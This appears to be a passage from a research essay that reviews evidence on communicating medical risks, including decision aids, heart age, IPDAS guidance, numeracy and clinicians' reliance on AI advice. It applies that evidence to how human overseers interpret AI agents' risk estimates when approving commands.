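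*Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review of 209 randomised trials, published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. The trials had 107,698 participants and covered 71 decisions, most often about heart treatments and cancer screening. They compared a decision aid with usual care, which could mean general information, a summary of clinical guidelines, material on another topic, or nothing.

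| Outcome | Effect of an aid compared with usual care | 95% interval | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 11.9 points higher | 10.6 to 13.2 | 107 |
| Accurate perception of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 |
| Decisional conflict: feeling uninformed | 10.0 points lower | 7.7 to 12.3 | 58 |
| Decisional conflict: unsure of own values | 7.9 points lower | 6.0 to 9.7 | 55 |
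| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 |
| Choice that fits the patient's informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 |

*Decisional conflict* is how uncertain people feel about a choice and their reasons for it. Stacey and colleagues rate the certainty of all these results as high except the last, which they rate as moderate. Decision aids made no difference to how much people regretted their decisions.

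Decision aids have a large effect on how accurately patients perceive risks. If 30 of 100 patients had an accurate idea of the risks after usual care, about 58 would have one after using an aid, and 42 still would not. The results on patients' feelings call for more caution, because people can usually tell whether they have received an aid, and most of the trial reports did not make clear who knew which patients had received one.

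### Why these trials say little about format

A decision aid adds several things to usual care at once. A similar trial with overseers could give one group a page with the failure rate of an agent's command, the possible damage and the alternatives, and another group only the command. If the first group made better decisions, nobody could tell whether "3 in 100" worked better than "3%" would have, or whether including the failure rate mattered at all.

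An earlier version of the Cochrane review comes slightly closer to testing format. According to Trevena and colleagues, patients were 1.7 times as likely to understand a risk accurately when their aid included an estimate of it, and the effect was larger when the estimate was given in numbers rather than words. That contrast is probably between different trials, so other differences between the aids could explain it. Trevena and colleagues also looked for comparisons among trials of screening aids. They could obtain three aids that gave numerical outcomes, but each used a different format and none of the trials compared formats.

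Aids vary a lot in how they present numbers, even though developers have shared standards. *A systematic review of patient decision aids for hypertension* scored aids from 1 to 4 on six criteria for presenting probabilities, such as naming the group of patients a figure applies to and keeping the denominator the same. One aid got the lowest score on all six criteria, and another got the highest on all six. An average over such different aids is weak evidence about any one way of writing a risk.

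The trials also treat decisions differently from a study of oversight. Stacey and colleagues made the option people chose a secondary outcome, because an aid is meant to help patients choose for themselves. In *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a meta-analysis of 19 trials, aids had no significant effect on whether men chose to be screened. Some men may still have changed their minds, because the screening rate stays the same if ten men decide against screening after reading an aid and ten others decide in favour. An overseer's approval rate can also stay the same while individual decisions change, but researchers can often find out which of the approved actions were harmful, and they have no comparable way to tell whether a man made the right decision about screening.

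The prostate aids also typically left out how accurate the screening test was. An overseer similarly needs to know how accurate a monitor is to interpret its flags.

### Heart age and percentages

Research on heart disease has compared formats directly. Doctors usually give the risk of a heart attack or stroke as a percentage over five or ten years. Some calculators convert it into a *heart age*, the age at which a person with ideal or average risk factors would have the same risk. A 50-year-old smoker, for example, might have a heart age of 62.

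*Interventions Using Heart Age for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Communication* (Bonner, Batcup and colleagues, 2021) covers five online experiments, with 5,514 participants, that compared heart age with a percentage. In one, 570 Australians aged 45 to 64 received their own result in one of the two formats. Two weeks later, 32% of the heart age group and 16% of the percentage group could recall their exact result. The heart age group found their result less credible. The groups did not differ in whether they intended to eat better, exercise more or stop smoking, or in what they reported doing two weeks later.

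Four of the five experiments generally found no effect on lifestyle intentions. In the fifth, a Dutch experiment that used hypothetical results, heart age made people more inclined to exercise and see a doctor, but not to eat better or take medication.

Bonner, Batcup and colleagues count four experiments in which heart age raised perceived risk, but their table of main findings shows a clear increase over percentages in only two. One of these two is the Australian experiment, and Schulberg, Ferry and colleagues (2022), in *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, report no significant difference in perceived risk for what appears to be the same study. The two reviews may draw on different questions from that study. Across these experiments, better recall and stronger emotions are more common than changes in what people plan to do.

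One reason may be that the advice to stop smoking does not depend on a risk threshold. Doctors give it to every smoker, so it does not change when a smoker learns that their risk is higher than they thought. Similarly, if a risk is already above an overseer's threshold, a format that makes it seem larger should not change their decision. This cannot be the whole explanation, because decisions about medication do depend on risk, and heart age did not affect those in the Dutch experiment either.

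Results from medical practice are harder to interpret because most of the trials combined heart age with counselling or other help. Four of five such trials improved patients' risk factors compared with usual care. In a Spanish trial described by Schulberg and colleagues, 2,844 public sector workers received a heart age, a percentage or only conventional advice. After a year, the average risk score had fallen by 0.4% with heart age and 0.2% with a percentage, and had risen by 0.24% with advice alone. Even in this trial, which favoured heart age, the difference between a percentage and advice alone (0.44) was about twice the difference between the two formats (0.2). Bonner, Batcup and colleagues found only one trial that directly compared the formats' effects on clinical outcomes, and it showed no difference.

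Across 31 studies of heart risk, Schulberg and colleagues found that behaviour changed most when people saw scans of their own arteries. Four of the five scan studies had no comparison group. In the fifth, a Swedish trial with 3,175 participants, the average risk score after a year had fallen by 0.58 among people who received a picture based on their scan and risen by 0.35 among those who received ordinary risk information. But the picture gave people new evidence about their arteries, not just a new format for the same risk, and a nurse also telephoned them. For an overseer, the nearest equivalent would be a list of the files a command is about to delete, instead of a stated 3% chance that it will delete something important.

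Heart age has spread partly because it is easy to explain. In *Cardiovascular disease risk communication in NHS Health Checks*, staff who carry out the checks in England said that patients grasped it more readily than a ten-year risk, and one staff member who had trouble understanding the ten-year figure preferred heart age for that reason. But heart age is less simple than it seems, because the result depends on whom the calculator compares the patient with. The same person can have an "old" heart on one website and a "young" one on another. An agent that described a command as "riskier than usual" would create the same problem, because the overseer wouldn't know what "usual" covered.

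### No best format

Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude from the Making Numbers Meaningful review that no format is best for every outcome or task. For example, relative risks persuade people more, but people calculate better with absolute risks. People also tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays for showing the difference between two risks, but have no consistent preference between the two for showing a single risk. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker therefore want writers to decide what a number is for before choosing its format.

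There could still be a best format for permission requests, even if there is none for patient aids in general. A patient aid has to inform people, leave them free to choose and perhaps help them remember the figures at their next appointment. A permission request only has to get the overseer to check when the risk is above their threshold and not otherwise. We can't identify the best format for that purpose from the review, because the studies it covers didn't score decisions this way.

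The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) collaboration gives developers of patient aids detailed advice, including 35 recommendations its experts made in 2021 on communicating probabilities. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared those recommendations with 1,119 findings from the review.

| IPDAS advice | Support in the review |
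|---|---|
| Use pictures that show the whole group, such as icon arrays | Strong |
| Avoid words alone, "1 in X" and relative risks, which can exaggerate | Strong |
| Keep denominators the same | Strong, for calculation |
| Put numbers in context, for example beside other risks | Weaker and less complete |
| Add labels that say whether a number is good or bad | Weaker and less complete |

None of the findings contradicted a recommendation. This is reassuring, but the review isn't an independent test of the IPDAS guidance, since Zikmund-Fisher helped to write both. The strong support for icon arrays is also limited, because it mainly concerns how large a risk seems, not whether people can find or remember the number.

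The guidance itself is in two papers, one of which is Bonner, Trevena and colleagues (2021), *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids*. They chose the studies by expert judgement instead of a systematic search. Three of their cautions bear on AI risk reports:

- Some newer studies suggest that people overestimate a risk when they see a word and a number together. This counts against labels such as "common (1% to 10%)".
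- People tend to avoid options whose probabilities are uncertain. An overseer who sees a risk of "1% to 5%" for one plan and "4%" for another might choose the second, even though the middle of the first range is only 3%.
- Calling a test result "abnormal" changed people's perceptions and intentions more than the numerical result alone. An agent that adds "high risk" to a 3% estimate may likewise find that overseers respond mostly to the label.

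### Personal values and right answers

Patients and overseers differ most in what counts as a good decision. *Beyond Fracture Probability* describes a survey that asked 332 women who had osteoporosis or were at risk of a fracture how high the risk would have to be before they accepted medication. The median answer was 10% among women who were good with numbers and 5% among those who were less so. At a 7% risk, a typical woman from the first group would decline medication and one from the second would accept it. Both could be right, because they may feel differently about side effects and broken bones.

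Two overseers at the same company have less room to differ than two patients do. Suppose a check takes 25 minutes and a failure wastes 500, so checking is worthwhile when the risk of failure is above 5%. At a 7% risk, accepting without checking loses 10 more minutes on average than checking. A format that leads overseers to apply different thresholds therefore causes mistakes, though in a patient trial the same effect may appear only as a difference in preferences.

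This difference should strengthen the effect of format on decisions close to the threshold. A patient who dreads surgery may refuse it whether the chance of complications seems to be 2% or 5%. An overseer rarely has such feelings about a database command, so their decision should depend more on how large the risk seems. The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. Participants earned money for better choices in both the bus experiment by Fernandes and colleagues and the loan experiment by He and colleagues, but the added information improved decisions only in the bus experiment. When a decision has a right answer, researchers can measure whether a format helps, but people may still not use the information.

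The difference also affects which formats are acceptable. IPDAS warns against "1 in X" partly because an aid shouldn't push patients towards an option. A company can legitimately push overseers who check too little to check more. But it would do better to openly change the threshold for checking, because a format that exaggerates every risk also makes safe actions look riskier.

### One decision or hundreds

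A patient usually uses a decision aid for one choice and may read it days before an appointment, whereas an overseer reads risk reports one after another and acts on each at once. Better recall after two weeks, the clearest advantage of heart age, therefore matters little to an overseer, who still has the figure on the screen when deciding.

Frequencies may be more meaningful to overseers than to patients because overseers make similar decisions repeatedly. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues point out that a patient either has a heart attack or doesn't, so "10 in 100" describes other people and expresses only a degree of confidence about that patient. For an overseer who approves hundreds of similar commands, "2 in 100 fail" is also a forecast of how often they will see failures. Whether overseers find frequencies more useful for this reason is untested.

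The effect of format should weaken if overseers learn how their decisions turn out, because they can then discover what a report means in practice. Li and Steyvers's participants learned from such feedback to correct for confidence that was too high or too low, and participants in the dating experiment by Yin, Vaughan and Wallach stopped responding to a high stated accuracy once they had seen the system's results. But both experiments gave people many chances to see mistakes. When failures are rare or come to light months later, an overseer is more like a patient, who has to take the number on trust.

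Fatigue should also weaken the effect of wording, since wording can't help overseers who have stopped reading. Anthropic's testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command late in a session, but they all saw the same style of request, so this doesn't show whether another format would have held their attention longer.

Even a weak effect can add up over many decisions. If a format prompts a needless 5-minute check on 2% of an overseer's 250 weekly approvals, those checks take 25 minutes a week. Reading time adds up faster. Stacey and colleagues found that consultations took 1.5 minutes longer when doctors and patients used an aid together, which is little extra time for a decision about surgery. Adding 1.5 minutes to each of 250 approvals would take the overseer more than six hours a week.

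Time pressure should therefore increase the advantage of formats that are quick to read, and could make an otherwise useful detail a hindrance. The evidence comes from two experiments in which people did two tasks at once. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiment, an extra alert level sometimes made pilots less accurate. In Du and colleagues' experiment, students did better at the joystick task when given predictive values than when given hit rates, which they had to do more work to interpret. Neither experiment varied the time limit, so they are only indirect evidence about hurried overseers.

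### Skill with numbers

Patients differ widely in *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers. Bonner, Trevena and colleagues cite an estimate that 19% of adults in 23 OECD countries can do only simple operations such as counting, sorting and basic arithmetic. People with low numeracy tend to overestimate risks, and framing, mood, anecdotes and evaluative labels influence them more. If overseers are better with numbers than the average patient, framing, anecdotes and evaluative labels should affect them less.

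However, numeracy doesn't protect people from every format effect. The "1 in X" effect seems to be no stronger in people with low numeracy than in others, so engineers may be as susceptible to it as patients. Although numeracy seems to weaken the effect of formats that distort a number, it can strengthen the effect of formats that make a number easier to use. In the experiment on animated icon arrays by Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, only the more numerate participants benefited from a static array.

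Bonner, Trevena and colleagues report that good number skills lead to better decisions mainly in people who are also confident in those skills. An arithmetic test alone may therefore be a poor predictor of which overseers will use percentages well.

### Clinicians as the closest comparison

The Making Numbers Meaningful review left out professional audiences, so clinicians in other studies are the best available comparison for trained overseers. Only a few studies have measured clinicians' numeracy, mostly with small convenience samples. Doctors generally do much better than the public, but a substantial share lack some of the numerical skills that medicine requires. The physicians tested by Hefter and colleagues did no better than students at combining a hit rate with a base rate, so medical training evidently doesn't remove the need for a clear format in that task. There is less reason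 to expect format to matter when the number is simple. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review about the panels that write clinical guidelines, cites an experiment in which numerical presentation and framing had no effect on how well either consumers or biomedical students understood plain summaries of research.

Experts also bring their own view of a case, which can leave any report with little influence. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience judged 24 sets of images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then again after seeing an AI's advice.

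| First answer and AI advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | 82 (14%) |

After seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists changed 139 wrong answers to correct ones and 82 correct answers to wrong ones. The net gain of 57 in 5,352 judgements matches the rise in accuracy of 1 percentage point that Küper and colleagues report. If the dermatologists had accepted the AI's answer every time they disagreed with it, they would have gained 815 correct answers, or about 15 percentage points. They were slightly more likely to switch when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so these figures are no evidence that they could tell good advice from bad. By a broader measure, however, Küper and colleagues found that they relied slightly more on correct advice. More experienced dermatologists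 relied on the AI less, but this effect was very small.

If these dermatologists had already settled on their first answer, no wording could have made much difference to them. Format would likewise have less effect on overseers who form their own judgement first. This applies less to people who approve an agent's commands, because they seldom work out their own solution before they see the agent's.

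Expertise protects people less when a report tells them what to do. In the crisis hotline experiment by Adam and colleagues, biased recommendations swayed clinicians about as much as they swayed non-experts. The clinicians saw the advice before giving their own answer, as overseers of agents usually do. The resistance to advice that Küper and colleagues observed in professionals may therefore not extend to overseers, and the format of a recommendation could matter as much for them as it does for lay people.
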